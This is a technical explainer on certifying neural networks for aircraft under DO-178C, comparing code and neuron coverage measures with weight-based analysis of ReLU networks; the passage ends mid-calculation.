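# Verifying and validating neural networks in safety-critical aircraft systems: analysis of the trained model compared with conventional software testing

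## How aircraft software is assured and what a neural network is

Civil aviation authorities, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), approve an aircraft's software before the aircraft enters service. They do so largely by examining how the developers worked: the written requirements, the code that implements them, the tests that check the code against the requirements, and the records that link them all. To build a neural network, developers instead choose a general formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure called training sets those numbers from examples. Engineers want to use neural networks for tasks whose rules nobody has managed to write down, such as finding a runway in a camera image, and to replace calculations too heavy for an aircraft's computer. Showing that a network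 is fit for a safety-critical job is hard because the established checks examine requirements and code, and engineers can learn almost nothing about a network's behaviour by reading its code.

Verification means showing that a product meets its stated requirements. Validation means showing that the requirements themselves are the right and complete ones for the intended use. Suppose a requirement calls for a terrain warning at 500 feet when crews need it at 1,000. Software that warns at 500 feet passes verification, and only validation can catch the mistake. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation set", which is something else: a batch of data for choosing between candidate networks.)

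In civil aviation, validation and verification are largely covered by different documents. ARP4754A, a set of guidelines from the standards body SAE International, covers the aircraft and its systems, including the validation of their requirements. DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) covers software. A developer who applies DO-178C starts from system requirements that have, in principle, already been validated.

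### Failure severity and the assurance level

Safety engineers begin by listing a system's functions and the ways each can fail. They grade each failure by its worst effect, and the grade sets the design assurance level (DAL) of whatever implements the function. The DAL determines how many objectives, or separate items of evidence, the developer must present to the authority. The counts below come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing avionics software.

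| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated frequency per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion or less | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million or less | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 or less | 62 |
| D | Minor | more than 1 in 100,000 | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | no limit | 0 |

The frequencies apply to the failure of an aircraft function, and nobody computes one for the software inside it. *AFE 87* (2020), a study of machine learning that the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute ran with members from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA among others, describes the safety assessment of software as purely qualitative. Engineers assume that the work required at the assigned level keeps dangerous design errors out. A pump wears out at a measurable rate, whereas a programming error gives the same wrong output every time the same conditions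 recur. Testing cannot supply a figure either, because a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) links the industry's reliance on coverage measures to this problem, since engineers who have no objective statistical test of software quality ask instead how thoroughly they have tested.

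The level depends on what a component is used for, whatever its technology. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, analysed a small neural network that uses current and voltage to identify which lamp is plugged into an aircraft computer. If the network recognises no lamps at all, the failure has no safety effect in cabin lighting but is hazardous in emergency lighting. Mistaking another device for a lamp and powering it as one could start a fire, so that failure is catastrophic. Designers can sometimes give a component a lower level by backing it up with an independent one, but this works only if the two do not fail together.

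### Requirements, tracing and tests under DO-178C

The developer first turns the system requirements into high-level software requirements, which state what the program shall do, and then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. Design choices along the way can create further requirements, such as the size of a buffer. These are called derived requirements in the standard, and the developer must write them down too. At level D, the authority may look for assurance of the high-level requirements only, but from level C upward the evidence must also cover the low-level requirements.

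Engineers next trace the software in both directions. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes how they link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines, and the test results. They follow the links down from a requirement to find anything missing, and up from the code to check that every line has a reason to exist. A line without one may be an unintended function, which is a safety concern.

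Testers then write tests from the requirements, using both normal and abnormal inputs. The expected results also have to come from the requirements, because a tester who works from the code will tend to accept whatever it does as correct and cannot notice a requirement that the programmer forgot.

These tests can still leave some code untouched. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, a requirement to set x to twice y might be coded as 2·y, y + y or y / 0.5, and the tester does not necessarily know which. Bigger choices of this sort add branches that no requirement mentions. The developer therefore also measures structural coverage, which shows which parts of the code the requirement-based tests exercised. Where there is a gap, the developer has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

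DO-178C has three main grades of structural coverage, and the strictness rises with the level.

Statement coverage, required from level C upward, means that every statement ran at least once during testing. It is a weak check, as an example from Hayhurst and colleagues shows. Their program divides z by x if x > 1 and y = 0, and then adds 1 to z if z = 2 or y > 1. A single test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 runs every statement. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first condition, the test would miss the error because the result would be the same.

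Decision coverage, at levels A and B, means in addition that every decision came out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), at level A alone, adds that each condition inside a decision must affect the outcome independently. Suppose a program sounds a warning if the landing gear is up (A) or the flaps are up (B). The decision is "A or B", and three tests give MC/DC:

| Test | A | B | A or B |
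|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | false |

Only A changes between tests 1 and 3, and the outcome changes too, so A affects the outcome on its own. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for B. Tests 1 and 3 alone would satisfy decision coverage, but a program that ignored the flaps would pass both. The three tests would also catch an "and" typed by mistake, because test 1 would come out false where the requirement calls for true.

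Even MC/DC can miss errors. If the code used an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of the conditions is true, it would give the same results as the correct code in all three tests. Only a test with gear and flaps both up would reveal the difference. MC/DC accepts this limitation to reduce the number of tests. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, but 2ⁿ to cover every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues list two expressions with 36 conditions or more in the software of five level A units. For 36 independent conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while covering every combination takes about 69 billion, or nearly 22 years of testing at a hundred tests a second.

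All three grades concern a program's branching. They reveal little about its arithmetic, and a neural network is almost all arithmetic. A statement that multiplies by 0.7 instead of 0.5 still runs completely, and only a comparison with the correct expected result exposes the error.

### The formula of a network

The unit of a network is the neuron, which is a short calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the products, adds one further number called the bias, and puts the sum through a nonlinear activation function σ:

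output = σ(w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + wn·an + b)

The a's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the bias, which engineers often count among the weights. The most common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the larger of zero and its input. With weights 2 and −1, bias 0.5 and inputs 1 and 3, the sum is 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, so a ReLU neuron returns 0. Older activation functions, such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, are smooth curves that level off at both ends.

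Neurons sit in layers. In a feedforward network the numbers pass from the input through one layer after another to the output, with no loops. If a(0) is the list of inputs x, and W(k) and b(k) hold the weights and biases of layer k, a network with m hidden layers computes

a(k) = σ(W(k)·a(k−1) + b(k)), for k = 1, …, m

y = V·a(m) + c

where V and c are the weights and biases of the output layer. The whole network is therefore one fixed function from x to y. Without the activation functions the layers would be pointless, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, and the network could represent nothing except straight-line relationships.

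AVSI's example network has three inputs, three hidden layers of six neurons and two outputs. If every neuron has a bias, this small network has 122 adjustable numbers, while Durand and colleagues say many of the models they have in mind have millions. Because each neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, each weight affects the network's response to a great many inputs and rarely corresponds to anything mentioned in a requirement.

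### Training, inference and networks that go on learning

In the most common form of training, the developer collects examples of inputs with the outputs they should produce. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The training program calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this many times over the training examples. Developers hold back some examples as a validation set for choosing between candidate networks, and others as a test set for evaluating the chosen network. Because the training loss is calculated only on the training examples, training does not directly constrain the network's output for inputs that lie between them.

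Inference means running the trained network with its weights frozen. A frozen feedforward network is mathematically deterministic, so the same input gives the same output. In practice, parallel execution and hardware-specific optimisations on graphics processors can make the output vary slightly, as Luettig and colleagues note.

The FAA calls systems that keep adjusting their weights in service "learning" and those with frozen weights "learned". *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports this distinction from the agency's 2024 roadmap, which limits the first approvals to frozen networks. Durand and colleagues exclude learning in flight because, after the first adjustment, the aircraft is running a network that nobody has verified. AVSI adds that two aircraft of the same type would soon carry different software, crews could not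 train for a system that behaves consistently, and a system might learn the wrong behaviour. To make use of flight data, AVSI recommends collecting it, retraining on the ground, verifying the new frozen network and certifying it again.

Machine learning can also be used only on the ground. An engineer might use it to tune the feedback settings of a flight control system, then fix the resulting values in ordinary software. The only learned parts of the aircraft's software are then a few constants, so conventional assurance is enough.

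### The training process, the model and the code

Evidence about a frozen network can concern any of three objects, and good evidence about one does not carry over to the others.

The training process consists of the data and their labels, the settings, the random seeds, and the tools and machines used. An engineer can ask whether the examples represent flight conditions and whether another team could repeat the training. The model is the trained network as a mathematical function, separate from any program that computes it, and an engineer can ask whether that function meets the requirements. The code is the program that computes the model on the aircraft's processor, with limited precision, memory and time. An engineer can ask whether it computes the model faithfully.

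Careful training can still produce a function that is badly wrong for some inputs where training examples were scarce. Errors can also arise when a sound model is transferred to the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that developers train on powerful machines with tools that may not suit embedded systems, which can introduce differences between the two environments. If the weights are wrong, even faultless code that implements them exactly will compute wrong answers.

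How much a model's history matters is open to dispute. Durand and colleagues argue that the network's structure and weights, together with a test set the developers have never seen, are enough for an authority to rebuild the model and check its performance, much as it would test a piece of hardware. The same training data could produce many different models anyway. The argument is strong for the weights, but it depends on the test set representing real operation. Checking that requires knowing where the data came from, which is a question about the development process.

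### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network is an invented example, with round numbers in place of trained weights. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden ReLU neurons:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 + h2

The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.2. For example, y could be a command to a piece of equipment for which values above 1.2 are unsafe. The operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the network is meant to work, is the square where x1 and x2 are both between 0 and 1.

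In the general notation, h1 has weights 1 and −1 with bias 0, h2 has weights 1 and 1 with bias −1, and the output layer has weights 1 and 1 with bias 0, which makes nine numbers in all. The model is the three equations. The code might be three lines of C, and a programmer could easily trace each line to an equation. None of the nine numbers is 1.2.

### The gap between the standards and learned behaviour

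In a gap analysis that it approved for public release in June 2020, AVSI compared what existing assurance standards presuppose with what neural networks can provide. According to AVSI, conventional assurance supports the claims that software does what its requirements specify and that it does nothing else. Testing against requirements supports the first claim, and a structure that engineers can inspect and trace supports the second, but learned behaviour weakens both claims.

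Nobody can write a full specification for recognising a pedestrian, so training examples fill part of that role. AVSI says that, at the current state of practice, a training set is "not an adequate substitute for a specification", because the set may be incomplete and nothing guarantees that it represents the possible inputs. Also, if the data are the specification, there is no separate standard for judging whether the data are wrong.

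According to AVSI, a developer can extract every weight and connection of a network and still have no description of its intended behaviour, so the implementation cannot be traced back to the requirements. Structural coverage is also less useful as evidence because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues remark, a single test can exercise every neuron.

Luettig and colleagues identify more exactly where the chain breaks. A developer of a learned system can still write high-level requirements, derive performance and data requirements from them, and trace those to actual datasets, which replace the low-level requirements. The missing link is between the datasets and the network's behavior. This diagnosis is more useful than a general complaint about black boxes because it shows which parts of the old method still apply.

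A neural network can also make errors and still meet its requirements, whereas a failed test in conventional software is a defect that somebody fixes. Luettig and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a requirement that a network recognise an object with 98% probability. Even if tests show that the network meets it, the safety engineer still has to deal with the other 2% and with performance on data that the tests did not include. Aircraft designers often run copies of one program on several computers to guard against a computer failing, on the assumption that the program itself is correct. Copies of one network make the same mistake at the same moment, so AVSI warns that redundancy strategies may have to change.

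A frozen neural network gives the same output for the same input, whether or not engineers understand its internal states. This weakens one of the eight challenges AVSI lists, that claims of repeatability may not be trustworthy even for a frozen network because engineers may not fully understand those states. Engineers cannot predict from reading the weights what the network will do with an input they have not tried, but that is a separate, serious problem.

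The second gap analysis, the Statement of Concerns, came from a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE. According to Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), in *EUROCAE WG114*, the group has more than 500 engineers, including regulators, and the document contains a classification of AI techniques, a comparison with existing standards, areas of concern, next steps, and use cases for aircraft and ground-based air traffic systems. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) is the American edition, and it covers standards for hardware and whole systems as well as software. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarize the concerns as largely matching AVSI's, with more weight on the problem of integration, because engineers express a network's performance as a probability, while the designers of the conventional systems it feeds expected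 a definite answer.

The two analyses differ in tone. AVSI calls the present guidance "necessary but insufficient", meaning that it still applies to any software that implements a network but needs additions. The catalogue entry for EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) says the existing standards "cannot be reliably used". AVSI's wording has held up better, because the draft standard the committee later wrote leaves DO-178C unchanged for the code and adds a new layer of work above it, called learning assurance, for the data and the model.

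That draft is behind schedule. In its February 2021 roadmap, the committee planned to publish the first issue in 2022. In June 2026 ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, still listed it as work in progress, with publication planned for the end of the year.

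## What software tests and coverage measures show about a network

Engineers can measure structural coverage on the program that runs a neural network, as they do for other software. But coverage reaches 100% almost immediately, whether the network is good or bad.

### Why one input can run every line

The program for a frozen feedforward network is short. Three nested loops step through the layers, the neurons in each layer, and the inputs to each neuron. The innermost loop multiplies each input by its weight and adds the product to a running total. The program then adds the bias and applies the activation function, which for ReLU takes a single "if" to check whether the total is above zero. Because the weights are stored in a table in memory, the same few lines can run a network of a hundred neurons or a million.

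Every input sends the program through all three loops, so one test achieves statement coverage. Each loop's condition is true while the loop runs and false when it ends. The program executes the ReLU "if" once for every neuron, so an input that turns one neuron on (total above zero) and leaves another off makes its condition both true and false, which completes decision coverage. The same test also achieves MC/DC, the strictest coverage grade in DO-178C, because each decision contains only one condition. If the programmer uses the processor's "maximum" instruction for ReLU, there is no "if" to cover.

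*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on fifteen networks that recognised handwritten digits, classified photographs, steered a car or detected malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code in all fifteen, and one input was enough for most of them.

A network's code leaves no coverage gaps for the developer to investigate. Good and bad networks differ in their weights, which code coverage does not measure.

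### A faulty network that passes

Coverage is more likely to be informative if the code has a separate "if" for each neuron. An example is the invented network from the previous section, where h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 + h2 must never exceed 1.2 for inputs between 0 and 1.

The input (1, 0.5) makes both sums 0.5, so both neurons are on and y is 1. The input (0, 0.5) makes both sums −0.5, so both neurons are off and y is 0. The two inputs make each "if" true once and false once, which satisfies MC/DC, and both outputs meet the requirement.

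Suppose training had produced a different first neuron:

h1 = max(0, x1 − 3·x2 + 1)

Its sum is again 0.5 at (1, 0.5) and −0.5 at (0, 0.5), so the two tests still give 1 and 0, and coverage is still complete. But at (1, 0) the first neuron returns 2 and the second returns 0, so y is 2 and the network violates the requirement.

The two tests covered only two of the four activation patterns, both neurons on and both neurons off. An obvious remedy is to add a test for each of the other two patterns, as in the third and fourth rows of this table.

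| Input | h1 | h2 | y, original network | y, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | on | on | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0.5) | off | off | 0 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | on | off | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| (0.7, 0.9) | off | on | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (1, 0) | on | off | 1 | **2** |

The first four tests cover every activation pattern, yet the faulty network passes all of them. The third and fifth inputs produce the same pattern, but the faulty network returns 0.5 for one and 2 for the other. The output can change with the inputs even when the same neurons stay on.

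Testing would soon find this fault. The faulty output exceeds 1.2 over 12% of the input square, so at least one of twenty random inputs would fall in that region with a probability of about 92%. A tester who tries extreme values would also try the corner (1, 0). But a network that reads a 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, roughly 10²³⁶. A fault can occupy a far smaller share of such a space, and in a deeper network the worst output need not be at a corner. No number of passed tests could prove that the original network is sound, but its weights allow a proof, which the next section gives.

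### Neuron coverage

Because code coverage ignores the weights, researchers moved the measurement from the code to the neurons. Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage, the fraction of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold t for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = (neurons with output above t for some test input) / (all neurons)

Each layer's outputs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 so that one threshold can be used for the whole network. With the threshold at 0.75, the ten inputs that had caused every line of code to run reached at most 33.1% neuron coverage, and only 0.3% on one of the photograph networks. Even the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on the three digit networks.

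So neuron coverage is harder to satisfy than code coverage, at least when the threshold is high. Testers are free to choose the threshold, and coverage depends heavily on it. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured neuron coverage on eight networks before altering any images. Average coverage was 86% at a threshold of 0 and 1% at a threshold of 0.75. At a threshold of 0, the invented network and its faulty version both reach 100% coverage with the single input (1, 0.5).

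The argument for neuron coverage is that each neuron detects its own feature of the input, so a neuron that no test activates represents something the network learned but the tests missed. Pei and colleagues offer some evidence from a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons, of which an image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for images of different digits.

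Harel-Canada and colleagues doubt that each neuron detects a single feature, because visualisation research has found many neurons that respond to a mixture, such as cats, foxes and cars. They add that neuron coverage would be a weak measure even if each neuron did. If one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single image containing both gives full coverage of the two without testing a stop sign on an empty road. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, but a test suite can achieve full neuron coverage by producing only the one in which every neuron is active.

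Later measures are finer. Some divide each neuron's range of outputs in training into sections and count how many the tests reach. Others count outputs outside that range, or record which neurons are most active in each layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that computes these measures, along with a version of MC/DC for networks, and applies it to image classifiers and to TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images.

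### MC/DC for pairs of neurons

Sun, Huang and colleagues, including researchers from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, adapted MC/DC to neural networks in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Because a neuron's value is computed from the layer before it, they treat the neuron as a decision and the neurons that feed it as its conditions. Tests must cover pairs of neurons in adjacent layers, and each pair takes two test inputs. A neuron "switches" if it is on for one input and off for the other. The team defines four criteria, all of which require that the other neurons in the earlier layer do not switch.

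| Criterion | Neuron in the earlier layer | Neuron in the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | switches | switches |
| Value-sign | changes in value, does not switch | switches |
| Sign-value | switches | changes in value, does not switch |
| Value-value | changes in value, does not switch | changes in value, does not switch |

The developer defines how large a change in value must be to count. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the later neuron's sum to at least double for the sign-value criterion and to grow at least fivefold for the value-value criterion. Coverage is the share of all neuron pairs that the test suite covers. Two adjacent layers of 100 neurons already form 10,000 pairs, so the team groups neurons in large networks to keep the work manageable. Full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage, because a neuron that switches must have been on for one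 of the inputs, but full neuron coverage does not imply full sign-sign coverage.

The analogy with MC/DC is loose. MC/DC requires the other conditions to keep their values while one changes, whereas the network version only requires the other neurons to stay on the same side of zero and lets their magnitudes change freely.

Tests can achieve sign-sign coverage of a pair of neurons without demonstrating that the first can switch the second. This happens in an example that Sun and colleagues use to illustrate the measure. Three neurons feed a later neuron with weights 2, −7 and 1. Between the two test inputs, the outputs of the three go from 0.4, 0 and 0 to 0, 2 and 0. Only the first neuron counts as switching, because the definition treats a sum of exactly zero as on. The later neuron's sum drops from 0.8 to −14, so it switches too, and the pair counts as covered. But the −14 comes entirely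 from the second neuron, whose output of 2 is multiplied by −7. If that output had stayed at 0, the later neuron's sum would have fallen only to 0, and the later neuron would still count as on.

A stricter measure, which Sun and colleagues call safety coverage, requires one test in every region of inputs that share an activation pattern. They consider it computationally infeasible for networks of realistic size. It can fail even where it is feasible, since the first four tests in the earlier table achieve it.

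### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Sun and colleagues judged their criteria by how many adversarial examples the resulting tests contained. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that should get the same label as a nearly identical, correctly classified one, but the network labels it differently.

The test generator starts from a known input and fixes which neurons are on, except for the change the criterion requires. ReLU neurons then behave as linear formulas, so a standard optimisation program can find the closest second input that meets the condition. The experiments used ten networks trained to recognise digits, with three to five hidden layers and at least 97% accuracy. Sign-sign coverage ranged from 86.7% to 100%, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples. For the value-value criterion, adversarial examples made up 4.5% to 21.1% of the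 pairs.

The share of tests that were adversarial varied widely with the task and the search method. For VGG16, a large network that classifies photographs, Sun and colleagues sampled 2,000 pairs of neuron groups and used a faster approximate search, and 10.5% to 14.6% of the tests were adversarial. The 2019 version of the work, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, reports a share of 84.36% for a network that classifies small colour photographs.

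Those percentages have two possible explanations. The coverage criteria may steer the search towards weak spots, or a search for small changes near a correctly labelled image may find adversarial examples wherever it is run. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argue for the second in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. In a preliminary exploration, they found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural inputs were very sparse in it. They concluded that the reported fault detection probably came from the adversarial search and owed little to high coverage.

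DeepXplore gave similar results. It compares three networks trained for the same task and alters an input until they disagree, so nobody has to label the result by hand. Starting from 2,000 photographs and changing only the lighting, it found between 1,969 and 1,996 inputs on which one network disagreed with the others. When nearly every photograph has such an input close by, finding one reveals little about the coverage measure that guided the search. Pei and colleagues also tested the method on images of digits, both with and without neuron coverage as a goal. With it, the search found fewer disagreements in all three runs (776 against 871 in the first), but the altered images were more varied. The researchers consider this a benefit because many of the extra disagreements may share one cause.

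Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link between coverage and faults more directly. They took two standard algorithms for creating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards spreading activity across neurons, which raises neuron coverage. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, six that classify images and two that steer a car. For each network and algorithm, they computed the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images the network got wrong at each of four thresholds. Of the 64 correlations, two were strongly positive and 33 were negative.

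Raising neuron coverage also made the tests less realistic. Only one of 64 results linked higher coverage strongly with more natural images. In one experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues started with a balanced set of digit images and raised coverage by about 40%. The network then answered "8" 45% of the time, apparently because images of an 8 already activate more neurons. The researchers also examined images made by DeepXplore and by DeepTest, another tool guided by neuron coverage. Many driving scenes were completely white but still had the original steering angle as the correct answer.

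This design has a weakness as a test of coverage itself. The added term competes with the attack, and the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its greatest strength. Some of the negative correlation may come from this competition. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target for generating tests, but weaker evidence about test suites that happen to have high coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they are not calling the measure useless.

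*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compares coverage with the number of faults across selected subsets of test inputs. It concludes that coverage measures are not a good indicator of fault detection.

Other coverage measures might work better. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) introduced neural coverage, which has no threshold and is calculated over whole layers. It measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons vary over the test suite and how strongly they vary together. The paper reports that neural coverage correlates with a test suite's ability to reveal faults.

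Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that neural coverage does not behave as a coverage measure. Suppose two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the measure falls even though no tests were removed. The measure's designers avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the figure, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first, and 100 if 10 and −10 come first. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images twenty times and found differences of up to 10.42% between the highest and lowest figures. The measure also has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to tell when to stop testing.

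Kim and colleagues make the more general criticism that most studies of coverage count only adversarial examples as faults, although developers also make mistakes in the training code or its settings. In a small check, they seeded such mistakes to make 101 defective versions of a photograph classifier. The standard test images exposed 44 of these versions, and slightly perturbed copies of the images exposed 46. The difference is too small to rank the two sets. Neither set exposed half of the defective versions, though some seeded mistakes may barely have changed the trained network. There is still no comprehensive collection of real faults for comparing coverage measures.

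These results do not settle how an aviation authority should judge such measures, because DO-178C does not justify coverage by its correlation with faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that this correlation is also doubtful for conventional software. The standard uses coverage to check whether the tests and requirements are complete. If no test activates a neuron, the developer can ask whether the test data omit part of the operational design domain. But nobody can trace the neuron to a requirement, so it cannot reveal a missing requirement or count as an unintended function, as a stray line of code can. Neuron coverage can therefore help engineers choose test data, but it does not replace MC/DC in the argument for certification.

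### What conventional tests still catch

Inference code is simple, which makes code coverage uninformative about the network but also makes the code easier to test. A typical inference program performs the same multiplications in the same order and reads the same memory addresses for every input. An index that runs one place past the end of a table will therefore do so in every run, whereas in branching software the error could go unnoticed for years on a path that few inputs take. The running time also varies much less with the input than in software with many branches.

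In these tests, the model is the requirement the program must meet. An engineer computes the expected outputs independently and compares them with the program's outputs. If a programmer types x2 − x1 instead of x1 − x2 in the first neuron, the input (1, 0.5) produces 0.5 instead of 1, and the test fails. Loading an old weights file or reading a table by columns instead of rows usually changes the output just as visibly.

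Neuron coverage is modestly useful for checking that the program matches the trained model. A wrong weight affects the output only when its input is not zero and its neuron is on, so a neuron that stays off in every test can hide a corrupted weight. Activating each neuron once is not enough, however. If the faulty first neuron in the earlier example had come from a loading error rather than training, the inputs (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) would have missed it. The input (0.4, 0.3) would have caught it, because the model gives 0.1 there and the program would have returned 0.5. Testers can easily run thousands of such comparisons, since they compute the expected answers from the weights and nobody has to label an image.

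Testing for overflow requires deliberately extreme inputs. Developers often store weights and neuron outputs as 8-bit whole numbers between −128 and 127 to save memory and time. The network multiplies weights by outputs and adds up the products. The product of 127 and 127 is 16,129, and a 16-bit total can hold no more than 32,767, so adding a third such product would overflow it. A 32-bit total can hold 133,144 of them. Ordinary inputs may never bring the totals near the limit, and tests can reach full code coverage without including an input that does.

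Some faults appear only on the aircraft's own computer. The compiler may reorder the arithmetic, the processor may round differently from the training machine, and other programs may use the memory at the same time and delay the result. Engineers therefore still have to run requirement-based tests on that hardware, and these tests remain part of the evidence in the approvals developers have obtained under DO-178C (described in a later section). The tests compare the program with the model, so the program for the faulty network would pass all of them if it computed the outputs its weights give, including y = 2 at (1, 0).

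## Analysing the weights and activation functions

An engineer can use a frozen network's weights to work out how it behaves over whole regions of input without running any tests. The faulty network from the previous section passed one test for each activation pattern, but a few lines of algebra on its weights reveal the failure. The algebra is easiest when the activation function is ReLU.

### The linear pieces of a ReLU network

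A ReLU neuron returns its sum unchanged when it is on and 0 when it is off. Once an engineer fixes which neurons are on, no ReLU remains in the formula. Only weighted sums of weighted sums are left, and these collapse into one linear formula, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In the notation of the first section, let D(k) keep the sums of the neurons that are on in layer k and replace the rest with 0. Then

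a(k) = D(k)·(W(k)·a(k−1) + b(k))

and substituting one layer into the next gives the formula for that pattern. A ReLU network is therefore a patchwork of linear functions, one per activation pattern.

The pattern of on and off neurons also determines which inputs its formula applies to. Each neuron adds one inequality, which requires its sum to be above zero if the neuron is on, and zero or below if it is off. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a flat-sided region, which *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) calls an activation region.

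The invented network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons, h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), and the output y = h1 + h2. Each neuron can be active or inactive, which allows four activation patterns.

| h1 | h2 | Where the pattern holds | y | Corners of the region | y at those corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 > 1 | 2·x1 − 1 | (1, 0), (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 1, 0 |
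| on | off | x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x1 − x2 | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) | 0, 1, 0 |
| off | on | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 > 1 | x1 + x2 − 1 | (0, 1), (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) | 0, 1, 0 |
| off | off | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 0 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) | 0, 0, 0 |

Adding the two sums gives the first formula, (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 1) = 2·x1 − 1. The regions are the four triangles formed by the diagonals of the input square. Neighbouring formulas agree along the diagonals, so the output is continuous.

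Nobody could write out such a table for a large network. According to *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020), the number of pieces in trained networks typically grows as the number of ReLUs raised to the power of the number of inputs. With two inputs, ten times as many ReLUs would give about a hundred times as many pieces. With the thousand or more inputs of an image, the count is enormous. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman prove that no efficient method can count the pieces of every network with one hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one piece is hard.

 

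The number of pieces also depends on how a piece is defined, and Stargalla and colleagues found six conflicting definitions in the literature. Some define a piece by which neurons are active, others only by the function the network computes. In one of their examples, a network with six neurons has seven activation patterns but only three different formulas. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) notes that neighbouring patterns can share a formula, for example where the inputs switch off a whole layer.

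### Three upper bounds on the output

The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.2. An engineer can check this by calculating an upper bound, a number that y provably cannot exceed anywhere in the input square. If the bound is 1.2 or less, the requirement holds for every input.

Interval arithmetic needs the least computation because it tracks only the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) gives the general rule. The highest sum is the bias plus each positive weight times the highest value of its input and each negative weight times the lowest value of its input. Swapping the highest and lowest input values gives the lowest sum. Here x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. The sum x1 + x2 − 1 has the same range, so h2 also lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper bounds gives y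 ≤ 2, which is too high to prove the requirement.

A linear relaxation is more precise. It replaces the bent ReLU line with a triangle that encloses it. For a sum z between −1 and 1, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, write the triangle as three conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ½·(z + 1)

The third condition is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU curve. For a general range from l (below zero) to u (above zero), the line is h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l). In the invented network it gives

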